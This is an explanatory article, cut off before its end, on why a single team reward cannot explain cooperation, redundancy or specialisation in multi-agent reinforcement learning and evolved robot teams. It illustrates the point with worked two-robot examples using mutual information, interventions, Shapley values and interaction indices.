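# Why one team score cannot explain cooperation in learned multi-agent policies

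## What a team score measures

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together. The agents may be warehouse robots, units in a strategy game or copies of a language model. They are a team because they all receive the same reward, a number that goes up when the team does well. Evolutionary search can also produce such teams, by breeding them over many generations and keeping the ones that do best. Both methods use one number to guide the process, and researchers usually judge the finished team by that number too. It is called return or reward in reinforcement learning and fitness in evolutionary search, and "team score" here means either.

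A team score measures how much a team achieved. It is a poor guide to whether the members helped each other, got in each other's way or left the job to one member.

### Training on a shared reward

The usual formal model of a team task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The idea is simpler than the name. As Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the task runs in steps. At each step every agent picks an action on the strength of what it has observed so far, without access to what the others observe. All the actions take effect together, the world changes, and the team collects a single reward. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, write the model as

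$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, P, R, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states and $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward. $\mathcal{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, weights earlier rewards more than later ones.

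Each agent has a policy $\pi_i$, a rule that turns its own history of observations and actions into a probability for each next action. The policies taken together form the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, and its score is the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward that the team collects at step $t$, counting from 0. The sum runs over the $T$ steps of an episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a team that earns one point at the first step and another point two steps later has a return of $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. Training adjusts the policies to increase $J$.

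$R$ is a single number for all the agents' actions together, so an agent that stood still while its teammates finished the task receives the same reward as they do. The learning algorithm has to work out whose actions contributed to that reward. Many algorithms make this easier by using information about all the agents during training, though each agent acts only on its own observations afterwards. This helps the agents learn but doesn't change what $J$ measures.

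A metaheuristic, a general search method that improves candidate solutions using only their scores, works with even less information. In a genetic algorithm, for example, each candidate might be a long list of numbers that determines how every robot in a team responds to its sensors. The algorithm starts with, say, a hundred random lists, runs each one in the task and records its fitness, such as the number of objects the team brought home. Then it drops the worst lists, copies the best, splices some of them together, changes a few numbers at random and tests the new generation. After enough rounds the robots may be quite competent. They may or may not have divided the labour, because a change that raises fitness survives whether or not it has anything to do with teamwork.

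Nobody writes the rules that either process produces, and they are hard to read afterwards. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the high-capacity neural networks that usually hold the policies. Many of these networks carry memory from step to step as hidden numbers, which give little insight into the information behind a decision. An engineer could print every weight in two robots' networks and still not know whether one robot is waiting for the other, which is why people call such policies black boxes.

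An engineer would like to know whether a team's agents cooperate, whether they are redundant and whether they specialise. Cooperation means that one agent's actions help another agent or the team succeed, as when one person steadies the ladder while another changes the bulb. Agent redundancy means that two or more agents do the same work, or could do it, so that losing one does little harm. It can be wasteful, as when two flatmates each buy milk on the way home, or useful, as when each carries a key in case the other loses theirs. Role specialisation is a lasting difference in what the agents do, as when one of two people in a café makes the coffee all day and the other takes the money. If they swapped places every few minutes, they would be dividing the work without specialising.

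None of these appears as a term in $J$.

### Many policies, one score

Many joint policies that work in different ways produce the same team score, so nobody can tell from the score alone which policy produced it, or even what kind of teamwork was involved.

Simple counting gets part of the way there. Amato gives a formula for the number of deterministic joint policies when each of $n$ agents has $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations and the task lasts $H$ steps:

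$$\left(|A|^{\frac{|O|^H - 1}{|O| - 1}}\right)^{n}.$$

The inner exponent counts the observation histories an agent may have to respond to. In a three-step task where two agents each have two actions and two observations, each agent has seven possible histories. That gives each agent $2^7 = 128$ policies and the pair 16,384. With five steps, the pair has more than four quintillion. If the score records only success or failure, and chance plays no part, each of the 16,384 joint policies in the three-step task receives one of only two scores.

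Two ways of sharing the work get the same team score whenever they bring in equal rewards at the same times, because $R$ assigns a number to the state and the joint action, and $J$ adds up those numbers. Many policies also tie while differing only in what an agent would do after observations it never receives, but these ties are weaker evidence that the score cannot explain cooperation, since that is hardly a difference in teamwork.

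*s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents on a shared reward, supplies a current example. The reward for one attempt at a problem is

$$R = S\left(1 - \lambda \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the amount of text agent $i$ generated (in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce), $NL$ is the allowance for the whole team of $N$ agents, and $\lambda = 0.25$. A team of four that succeeds on half its allowance scores $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. It scores 0.875 if all four agents wrote equal amounts and built on each other's messages. It also scores 0.875 if two agents used up their full shares, one of them got the answer on its own, and the remaining two wrote nothing.

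Near-ties in team score also occur in experiments. In *Beyond Task Performance*, Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues (2026) simulated boats clearing floating plastic from a harbour, with scouts to find the waste and foragers to remove it. Over the same 100 episodes, boats trained by deep reinforcement learning removed an average of 98.68% of the waste, while boats following a greedy rule, which always chose the action with the largest immediate reward, removed 98.20%. The difference was well within the margin of error. Yet the greedy scouts kept going to the parts of the harbour left unvisited the longest, whereas the trained scouts apparently returned to places where they had already found waste. Cardei and colleagues call policies outcome-similar when their scores differ by no more than a small tolerance, and they compare such policies using process diagnostics, such as how often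 two agents pick the same task.

A team score can sometimes show that agents cooperated, when combined with knowledge of the task. In Level-Based Foraging, a grid world that researchers often use as a test, some food items can be collected only by several agents acting together. If a team scores more than it could have earned from the items one agent can collect alone, some of its members must have cooperated at some point. The score still doesn't show which agents cooperated, or whether it was always the same ones.

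### Producing cooperation and explaining it

People arguing over whether one number is enough tend to confuse whether training on that number can produce cooperation with whether the number can explain the resulting cooperation.

Most of the published dispute is about what maximising reward can produce. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine Richard Sutton's older conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward. Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (2021), which put forward the bolder hypothesis that reward maximisation is enough to drive intelligent behaviour in general. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects this and counts social intelligence among the abilities that reward maximisation cannot account for. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) instead disputes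 the view that methods built on one cumulative number are preferable to methods that keep objectives separate.

A shared score can produce cooperation in teams, though not always the kind a designer would want. In the doctoral thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained groups of pursuers to catch an evader that was faster than they were. Mutual reward was necessary for sophisticated coordination, but without a further constraint on the policies, the pursuers learned unfair strategies that steered the captures towards one of them. The form of the score also matters. *s³* rewards the team's best outcome rather than an average over agents, because an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

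Whichever side of this dispute is right, the team score doesn't explain how a team earned it. If Silver and colleagues are entirely right, a team trained on $J$ would learn to cooperate wherever cooperation raises $J$ enough. Somebody who had only the final value of $J$ would still not know whether this particular team had learned to cooperate or had earned its points some other way. If the critics are right and designers need several numbers, such as waste removed and fuel burned, those totals still leave out which robot did what. Silver and colleagues do write of "understanding" abilities as serving reward, but they are explaining why an ability would arise at all, not how a given pair of robots gets the floor clean.

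### How researchers judge teams

The best count of what researchers report, now some years old, is in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022). It covers 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2022 and records how each one evaluated its teams. Half the papers used win rate, 31.3% used return and 14.6% used reward. Of the 29 test environments in the sample, 19 appeared with only one type of metric.

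Gorsane and colleagues were mainly worried about whether the scores were reliable. About a third of the papers gave no measure of spread, and different papers could report very different results for the same algorithm on the same task. They proposed that researchers always report both return and the environment's own metric, such as win rate, over ten independent training runs with confidence intervals. This would make the score more reliable but no more informative about teamwork. They also found that by 2021 the best win rates were close to 100% on most of the popular maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small video-game battles that 37 of the papers used. When every serious method wins nearly every battle, the win rate hardly distinguishes the methods, let alone how they win.

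Recent papers describe much the same habits. Cardei and colleagues write in 2026 that evaluation still relies mainly on aggregate outcomes such as return, success rate or completion time, although they base this partly on the 2022 count. Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues tabulated sixteen studies of foraging, most of which involved teams and one of which used a genetic algorithm. Most of the measures were outcomes such as items collected, area covered and time taken, and only one study listed a measure of diversity. They argue that researchers who use deep reinforcement learning or a metaheuristic as the search method rely on a single reward or fitness value to interpret behaviour, and so cannot learn how cooperation, redundancy or specialisation arose. The formal model encourages this reliance on one score. For example, *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement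 Learning* (2026) defines the performance of a joint policy in the cooperative problem as expected discounted team return.

There are exceptions, some very thorough. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a new benchmark of team combat, can store 11,192 values per game, although it stores only sixteen by default. Of the full set, 81% record who did what to whom, such as which Priest healed which ally. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the lowest individual return alongside a collective return, defined as what the group produces "whoever receives it". It also averages each agent's return over many episodes to distinguish agents that take turns at a job that lowers their own return from agents that always do it.

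### Looking inside the policies

If the score does not reveal the teamwork, researchers can try to interpret the policies directly. Grupen's thesis calls multi-agent interpretability under-investigated, mainly in comparison with supervised learning, where a model makes one prediction at a time. With several agents deciding over many steps, there is combinatorially more to interpret, and the agents' behaviour can vary drastically with the environment or even the random seed of a training run. Changes in behaviour are also hard to detect from reward alone, and researchers have few other tools.

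Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) write in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that work on explaining reinforcement learning grows every year, but that interpretability is "anecdotal" in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning. Their list of open problems includes working out which agents have similar roles and how much each one contributes. This is a position paper meant to draw researchers to the topic, so it may overstate the gap, but other researchers report the same one. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) note in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most work on explaining reinforcement learning concerns single agents, and that cooperation is difficult to infer from raw records of what the agents did when each policy governs only its own agent. According to *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from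 Simple Rewards* (2026), methods that identify the observations behind an action typically cover one step at a time, and methods that summarise behaviour over longer stretches take too much computation to run beyond small single-agent settings.

Sun and colleagues point out that explanations built after training are approximations and can be wrong. Poupart and colleagues, who favour such methods, concede that there is no ground truth to check the explanations against. An investigator can check a measurement of behaviour more directly, by counting how often two robots went for the same object or by removing one robot and rerunning the task.

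## A two-robot example: the same score from different kinds of teamwork

Checks like these are easiest to follow on a team small enough to work out by hand. The two invented cases below each have two robots that follow very simple rules. Because the rules are known, a reader can see whether each measure detects the differences between the teams.

### Covering two sides

Two robots guard a market stall with a left and a right side. In each round, each robot goes to one side. The team scores 1 if the robots go to different sides and 0 if they go to the same side. Three teams play many rounds.

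- In Team A, robot 1 always goes left and robot 2 always goes right.
- In Team B, the robots swap sides by a shared clock. On even ticks robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, and on odd ticks they do the reverse. Neither looks at the other.
- In Team C, robot 1 tosses a coin to pick a side. Robot 2 waits a moment, looks where robot 1 went and takes the other side.

All three teams score 1 in every round, but only Team C has a robot that reacts to its partner. The teams are like three pairs of colleagues, each pair sharing two desks. The first pair always sit at the same desks, the second pair swap by a rota, and in the third pair one person sits anywhere and the other takes the free desk.

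### Mutual information between actions

An investigator might start by asking whether the robots' choices go together. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give the standard formula, which for the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ of two robots is

$$I(a_1; a_2) = \sum_{a_1, a_2} p(a_1, a_2) \log_2 \frac{p(a_1, a_2)}{p(a_1)\,p(a_2)}.$$

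Here $p(a_1, a_2)$ is the share of rounds in which that pair of actions occurs, and $p(a_1)$ and $p(a_2)$ are the shares for each robot's action on its own. If the choices are unrelated, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the logarithm is zero. With a base-2 logarithm the result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

In Team A only one pair ever occurs, robot 1 left and robot 2 right, so every probability in the formula is 1:

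$$I = 1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1 \times 1} = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

Robot 2's side is certain before anybody looks at robot 1, so there is no uncertainty left to reduce.

In Team B, left-right occurs in half the rounds and right-left in the other half. Each robot spends half its time on each side. The sum has two equal terms:

$$I = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

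Team C produces the same two pairs in the same proportions, because the coin is fair. Its mutual information is also 1 bit.

So a team that covers both sides perfectly gets zero, while Team B, whose robots ignore each other, gets as much as Team C. This matters because researchers use mutual information as a sign of influence. Grupen defines "instantaneous coordination" as the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's action at the next step, and reads a high value as influence and a low one as independence. Team B would get a full bit on this version too, because its robots swap sides at every tick, so robot 1's side now is always robot 2's side next.

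In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measured the statistical dependence between agents' simultaneous actions that the agents' current observations did not explain. They found it in 24 of 37 benchmark scenarios. They note that this measure cannot distinguish fixed roles from agents adapting to a partner, and that none of their information measures show causation. In ten scenarios they found no such dependence, although one agent's past did help to predict another's next action.

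Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a real version of Team B in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They fed the same random number to every agent at each step, which made the agents' actions informative about each other although no agent took another's action as an input. Their agents did better than several alternatives in games that needed coordination, so a shared signal can be a good way to run a team, but it is not the same as one robot responding to another.

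Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, found the same effect by accident. They trained two predators to chase two prey on a grid, where one predator could catch a prey alone. Each predator looked up the value of its possible moves in a table and took the best one. In one version, a predator with several equally good moves took the first on the list, which was a step to the right. On the larger of two grids, these predators had higher mutual information between their moves than predators that broke ties at random, in all 12 combinations of learning method and setting. Both were drifting right, but by the study's other measures they never coordinated.

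### Why correlation cannot separate Team B from Team C

Suppose an investigator records which side each robot chooses in a thousand rounds and counts the pairs. Apart from random variation in the coin flips, the counts for Team B and Team C are identical, so any statistic computed from them is identical too. For example, the correlation coefficient is $-1$ for both teams. In Team B the clock causes both choices, while in Team C robot 1's choice causes robot 2's. The counts are consistent with either explanation, so recording more rounds wouldn't help the investigator tell the teams apart.

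An observer could identify Team B by the regular alternation its clock produces. But if an engineer instead loaded the same random-looking list of sides into both robots overnight, the order of the rounds wouldn't identify the team either.

The investigator could also record the clock and compare only rounds with the same reading. Within those rounds, Team B's mutual information falls to 0 because each robot always does the same thing, while Team C's stays at 1. This works if the investigator knows which common cause to record, but it can also hide a real dependence. Robot 2's camera image in Team C shows where robot 1 went, so among rounds with the same image, robot 1 always goes to the same side and the mutual information is also 0. Janzing and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which one variable strongly influences another but the dependence disappears once the analysis accounts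 for a third variable that the first one copies.

### Forcing a robot's action

In a forced-action test, an experimenter overrides one robot's choice and leaves the other robot's rule unchanged. For example, the experimenter might send robot 1 to the right in every round.

Team A's robot 2 goes right as usual, so both robots are on the right and the score is 0. Team B's robot 2 still follows the clock. On even ticks it goes right and the robots collide, and on odd ticks it goes left and they cover both sides, so the average score is 1/2. Team C's robot 2 sees robot 1 on the right and goes left every time, so the score stays at 1.

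This works because forcing cuts the link between robot 1's side and whatever used to decide it, whether clock or coin. Any connection that survives must run from robot 1 to robot 2. Janzing and colleagues use the standard notation $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ when somebody sets $x$ by force, as opposed to $P(y \mid x)$, its probability when $x$ merely happens. In the ordinary rounds of both Team B and Team C, robot 2 is always on the left when robot 1 is on the right, so

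$$P(a_2 = \text{left} \mid a_1 = \text{right}) = 1.$$

When we intervene, the probability is 1/2 in Team B and 1 in Team C. The need to intervene has long been known in the study of complex systems, and *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) already treats it as well recognised.

Forcing each robot to each side gives the full set of average scores.

| Team | Nobody forced | Robot 1 forced left | Robot 1 forced right | Robot 2 forced left | Robot 2 forced right |
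|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The bottom row shows which robot follows the other. Forcing robot 1's action does not lower the score, because robot 2 adjusts, but forcing robot 2's action lowers it to 1/2, because robot 1 keeps tossing its coin. Mutual information cannot show who follows whom, because $I(a_1; a_2) = I(a_2; a_1)$.

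The table also shows why forcing one action may not be enough to tell the teams apart. Forcing robot 1 to go left gives a score of 1 in both Team A and Team C, but in Team A that is only because robot 1 was going left anyway.

An experimenter who can inspect the policies can run this test without the score. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) measures how agent $j$'s action would change if agent $k$ had acted differently in the same situation. The measure compares the probabilities of $j$'s actions given what $k$ actually did with the average probabilities over everything $k$ might have done. In Team C, robot 2 goes left with probability 1 after robot 1 goes right, compared with 1/2 on average, so the influence is $\log_2 (1 / \tfrac12) = 1$ bit. In Team B, with the clock reading held fixed, robot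 2 would have done the same thing whatever robot 1 did, so the influence is 0.

Averaged over many situations, this influence equals the mutual information between the actions given the situation. So mutual information can measure influence, but only under strict conditions. In the simplest version, the influencing agent must act first, and the calculation must hold fixed everything else that affects the other agent's decision, including its memory. Jaques and colleagues also note that one agent may influence another in an uncooperative way. If Team C's robot 2 copied robot 1's side instead of avoiding it, the influence would still be 1 bit, but the team would score 0.

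### One parcel and two robots

In the second case, the robots have a single parcel to deliver. The team scores 1 if the parcel reaches the door and 0 if it doesn't.

Team P and Team Q both score 1. In Team P, each robot can do the whole delivery, and the nearer one does it. In Team Q, robot 1 carries the parcel to a counter halfway across the room, and robot 2 carries it from there to the door.

A removal test takes a robot out and scores the team again. The score is $v(1)$ with only robot 1 present, $v(12)$ with both robots, and $v(\varnothing)$ with neither.

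| Robots present | Team P | Team Q |
|---|---|---|
| neither, $v(\varnothing)$ | 0 | 0 |
| robot 1 only, $v(1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| robot 2 only, $v(2)$ | 1 | 0 |
| both, $v(12)$ | 1 | 1 |

Removing robot 1 lowers a team's score by $v(12) - v(2)$, which is $1 - 1 = 0$ for Team P and $1 - 0 = 1$ for Team Q. Removing robot 2 lowers the scores by the same amounts. Team P's robots are redundant because either one alone earns the full score, while Team Q's robots score nothing without each other. The test doesn't show why Team Q's robots depend on each other. There may be a wall at the counter that no robot can pass, or robot 1 may have learned to stop there.

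Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, ran a removal test on six trained agents that gathered apples in a game called Harvest. One of them, Agent 5, seemed to wander without picking anything. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at around 450.

In the stall example, though, removing a robot doesn't distinguish Teams A, B and C. One robot can cover only one side, so all three teams' scores drop from 1 to 0.

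### Shapley values

Game theorists usually use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, to decide how much of a shared score each agent deserves. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain it by imagining that the agents arrive one at a time in random order. Each agent gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

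Two robots can arrive in only two orders. In Team P:

- If robot 1 arrives first, it adds $v(1) - v(\varnothing) = 1 - 0 = 1$. Robot 2 then adds $v(12) - v(1) = 1 - 1 = 0$.
- If robot 2 arrives first, it adds $v(2) - v(\varnothing) = 1$, and robot 1 then adds $v(12) - v(2) = 0$.

Each robot's average is $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$. In Team Q:

- If robot 1 arrives first, it adds $0 - 0 = 0$, and robot 2 then adds $1 - 0 = 1$.
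- If robot 2 arrives first, it adds 0, and robot 1 then adds 1.

Each average is again $(0 + 1)/2 = 1/2$, so the averages don't show that all the credit goes to whichever robot arrives first in Team P and whichever arrives last in Team Q.

With $n$ agents, the formula for agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

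where $N$ is the whole team, $S$ runs over every subteam without agent $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For two robots both fractions are 1/2, as in the hand calculation.

Team P and Team Q tie because of two properties of Shapley values. The values add up to the full team's score minus the score with no members present, and members that contribute equally to every subteam get equal values. So if two interchangeable robots score 1 together and 0 when both are absent, each gets 1/2, regardless of how they do the job.

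Heuillet and colleagues arguably read too much into nearly equal Shapley values. The other five Harvest agents had such values, and they took this, together with the reward, to show that the agents were cooperating. But five agents that each picked apples in their own corner could also have equal values, as could five partly redundant agents.

### The interaction index

A small change to the calculation separates the parcel teams. Instead of averaging what robot 2 adds with and without robot 1, subtract one from the other:

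$$I_{12} = [v(12) - v(1)] - [v(2) - v(\varnothing)] = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing).$$

For Team P this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, because robot 2 adds 1 on its own but nothing once robot 1 is there. For Team Q it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$, because robot 2 adds nothing without robot 1. If each robot instead delivered its own parcel worth 1/2, the result would be $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 0 = 0$, although the Shapley values would still be 1/2 each. A negative index means the robots can replace each other, and a positive index means they complement each other. Some authors call the positive case synergy, a word with a separate meaning in information theory.

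Atif and Atif used the same expression for their predators and called it "pair beats its parts". They replaced absent predators with ones that moved at random. Random predators occasionally catch prey, so $v(\varnothing)$ was not zero and the last term mattered. On the smaller grid, the trained predators took part in joint captures more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning methods and settings. The pair beat its parts in only two of the 24, and both gains disappeared when the predators always took their best move instead of acting at random a tenth of the time. Joint captures can be common without such a gain because two predators that each chase the nearest prey will often arrive together without either helping the other.

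For larger teams, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over the other members who might be present. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which follows a 1999 definition by Grabisch and Roubens, gives it as

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 2)!}{(n-1)!}\, D_{ij}(S).$$

Here $D_{ij}(S)$ is the same difference as in the two-robot calculation, except that the members of $S$ are present in all four scores.

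The average can again hide how the robots depend on each other. Suppose any two of three robots can deliver the parcel, but one alone cannot. If robot 3 is absent, robots 1 and 2 are both needed, and the difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. If robot 3 is present, either one is enough, and the difference is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Each case has weight 1/2, so the index is 0, the same as for robots that do not interact.

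Extending the index from pairs to trios doesn't solve the problem. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2024) shows that the three-player version is $+1$ both when the team needs all three players and when any one of them is enough. An investigator with a team of three would do better to look at all eight subteam scores.

### The same score under changed conditions

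Every entry in the two tables above is a team score, so a sceptic can fairly object that the score did explain the teamwork when somebody measured it more than once.

The sceptic is right, so we should claim only that one score from one condition cannot distinguish Team A from Team C, or Team P from Team Q. We can learn much more from a table of scores under interventions. For example, we can calculate the interaction index for the parcel teams from four scores alone.

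But the choice of intervention depends on what kind of teamwork the investigator suspects. Removing a robot distinguishes the parcel teams but is useless for the stall. Collecting more scores from the intact team may not help much either. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) started trained teams from many positions and counted a run as a failure if its total reward fell below a threshold. They acknowledge that this criterion cannot show whether a failure came from a clash between agents' choices or from one agent acting badly.

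To find starting positions likely to expose failures, Gross and colleagues compared the agents' own estimates of future reward, which a table of scores would not contain. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict roughly the same amount, so if one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. In most of the configurations tested, choosing starts this way exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone.

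### What the interventions cost

The number of subteams doubles with every added agent. Two robots have $2^2 = 4$ subteams, counting the empty one and the full team. Ten robots have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. If the task involves chance, each subteam must also be run for many episodes. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) found that exact Shapley values took about two hours to compute for a single step with 20 agents, so they proposed a faster estimate that idles one agent at a time in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*.

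Researchers can score every subteam when the team is small. *Det-MASO* (2026), which trains agents to generate signals for an investment portfolio, does this to compute its interaction indices exactly. For larger teams, researchers usually score a sample of subteams. *MACIE* (2025) draws random subteams, and so did Heuillet and colleagues, whose estimates for three equally fast predators were within about 5% of the exact values on average. Even with sampling, a thousand samples per agent took about ten hours for five Harvest agents on a six-core desktop processor.

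The result also depends on what replaces the missing robot. Suppose the experimenter switches off one of Team P's robots but leaves it standing in a narrow doorway. The other robot can't get past, so $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ both fall to 0, and the interaction index changes from $-1$ to $+1$. The two redundant robots now appear to need each other. Mahjoub and colleagues warn that an idle agent can obstruct its teammates in this way, and that few simulators let an experimenter remove an agent entirely.

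Heuillet and colleagues compared three stand-ins for a removed agent in Harvest: one that did nothing, one that acted at random, and one that copied a randomly chosen teammate's action. The Shapley values differed by an average of 73.1 reward units between the idle and copying stand-ins, and by 20.5 between the random and copying ones. The researchers preferred the idle stand-in because random agents ran into walls and stripped apple trees bare.

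With teams of language models, an experimenter may not want to leave a role empty. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) instead measures what each role adds when a strong model replaces a weak one. A team with a planner, a verifier and an executor needs eight tests, one for each combination of strong and weak models. The planner's value then shows how much a stronger planner helps, but not whether the team needs a planner.

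Forced actions have a similar problem. In a variant of Team C, robot 1 announces its chosen side by radio and robot 2 responds to the announcement. If the experimenter takes over only robot 1's wheels, the announcement will be wrong half the time, and the score will be 1/2, the same as Team B's, even though robot 2 is still responding to robot 1's announcements.

Finally, an intervention can put a policy in a situation it never met in training. Janzing and colleagues note that observation alone cannot show how a system would respond to combinations that never occur. Team A's robot 2 follows a written rule to always go right, but a trained network has no such rule. If it has never seen robot 1 on the right, it might carry on, freeze or turn round. Even in ordinary play, agents can reach states they have barely explored. On the larger grid, Atif and Atif's predators reached only about half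 of the possible states during training, and in at least 51% of their visits to a state, they had never tried the move they rated best there.

A good score under intervention is usually stronger evidence than a bad one. When Team P's robot 1 delivers the parcel alone, its success shows that it can do the task without its partner. If a trained robot fails alone, it may have needed its partner's help, or it may have failed because it was never in a room without a partner during training.

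## Evolved foraging robots: which runs divided the labour

The parcel robots followed rules that a reader could look up. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, instead used an evolutionary search to find the rules for a similar delivery task, which a robot can do alone or share with a partner via a halfway point. They ran the search 22 times and rewarded only the number of items delivered. They also recorded which robots carried each item, so they could check which runs had divided the labour and compare that with the scores.

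### A slope, a cache and a nest

The task is based on leafcutter ants. In species that harvest trees, some ants cut leaf fragments and let them fall, while others collect the fragments below and take them to the nest. In species that cut grass on level ground, the ant that cuts a fragment usually carries it all the way to the nest, at least when the nest is close.

The robot version takes place in a physics simulator, in a corridor just under ten metres long. The nest is at one end. Next to it is a flat area called the cache, then a slope with the source at the top. The source always holds five items, because the simulator replaces each one a robot picks up. Robots drive at 15 centimetres per second on the flat but at no more than 1.5 centimetres per second uphill, so each metre of climbing takes over a minute. An item dropped on the slope slides down at a metre per second and stops in the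 cache. Robots navigate by a distant light beyond the source, driving towards it to reach the source and away from it to reach the nest.

Before evolving anything, Ferrante and colleagues wrote three strategies by hand. A dropper climbs the slope once and stays at the top, pushing items over the edge. A collector stays at the bottom and carries items from the cache to the nest. A generalist climbs up, fetches an item and carries it to the nest itself. The researchers ran all 15 possible mixes of these strategies in a team of four robots ten times each, counting the items in the nest after 5,000 simulated seconds. Two droppers and two collectors did best, averaging 144.1 items. In a flat arena of the same size, the best team was four generalists, which averaged 120.2.

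So four robots collected 120 items in the flat arena without ever sharing a delivery. An experimenter has to know which arena a total came from to infer anything about teamwork from it.

### How grammatical evolution writes a controller

In the main experiment, the robots had no ready-made strategies. The researchers used GESwarm, a method that Ferrante, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues (2013) had previously tested on foraging robots. It uses grammatical evolution, a kind of genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a list of whole numbers that a grammar translates into a program.

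The grammar is a set of blanks, each with a numbered list of options for filling it. The example below is invented and much smaller than GESwarm's grammar.

| Blank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule list | one rule | one rule, then another rule list | | | |
| place | source | slope | cache | nest | |
| load | carrying | empty-handed | | | |
| action | pick up | drop | go towards the light | go away from the light | wander |

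Every rule has the form "if you are in [place] and [load], then [action]".

The numbers in a candidate's list are called codons. To fill a blank, the program reads the next codon $c$, divides it by the number of choices $r$ and takes the remainder:

$$\text{choice} = c \bmod r.$$

*PonyGE2* (Fenton, McDermott and colleagues, 2017), which describes a free software package for the method, gives the example of a codon of 6 and a blank with four choices. Dividing 6 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the choice labelled 2 fills the blank.

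Take the list 6, 9, 4, 11 and the grammar above:

1. The first blank is the rule list, with two choices. $6 \bmod 2 = 0$, so there will be one rule.
2. The place has four choices. $9 \bmod 4 = 1$, which is the slope.
3. The load has two. $4 \bmod 2 = 0$, which is carrying.
4. The action has five. $11 \bmod 5 = 1$, which is drop.

The result is "if you are on the slope and carrying, then drop", the central rule of a dropper.

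Mutation changes a codon at random. If the 11 becomes 13, the remainder is 3 and the rule becomes "if you are on the slope and carrying, then go away from the light". That robot carries its item down to the nest, as a generalist would. If the 11 becomes 16, the remainder is still 1 and the rule stays the same. Crossover swaps a stretch of codons between two parents.

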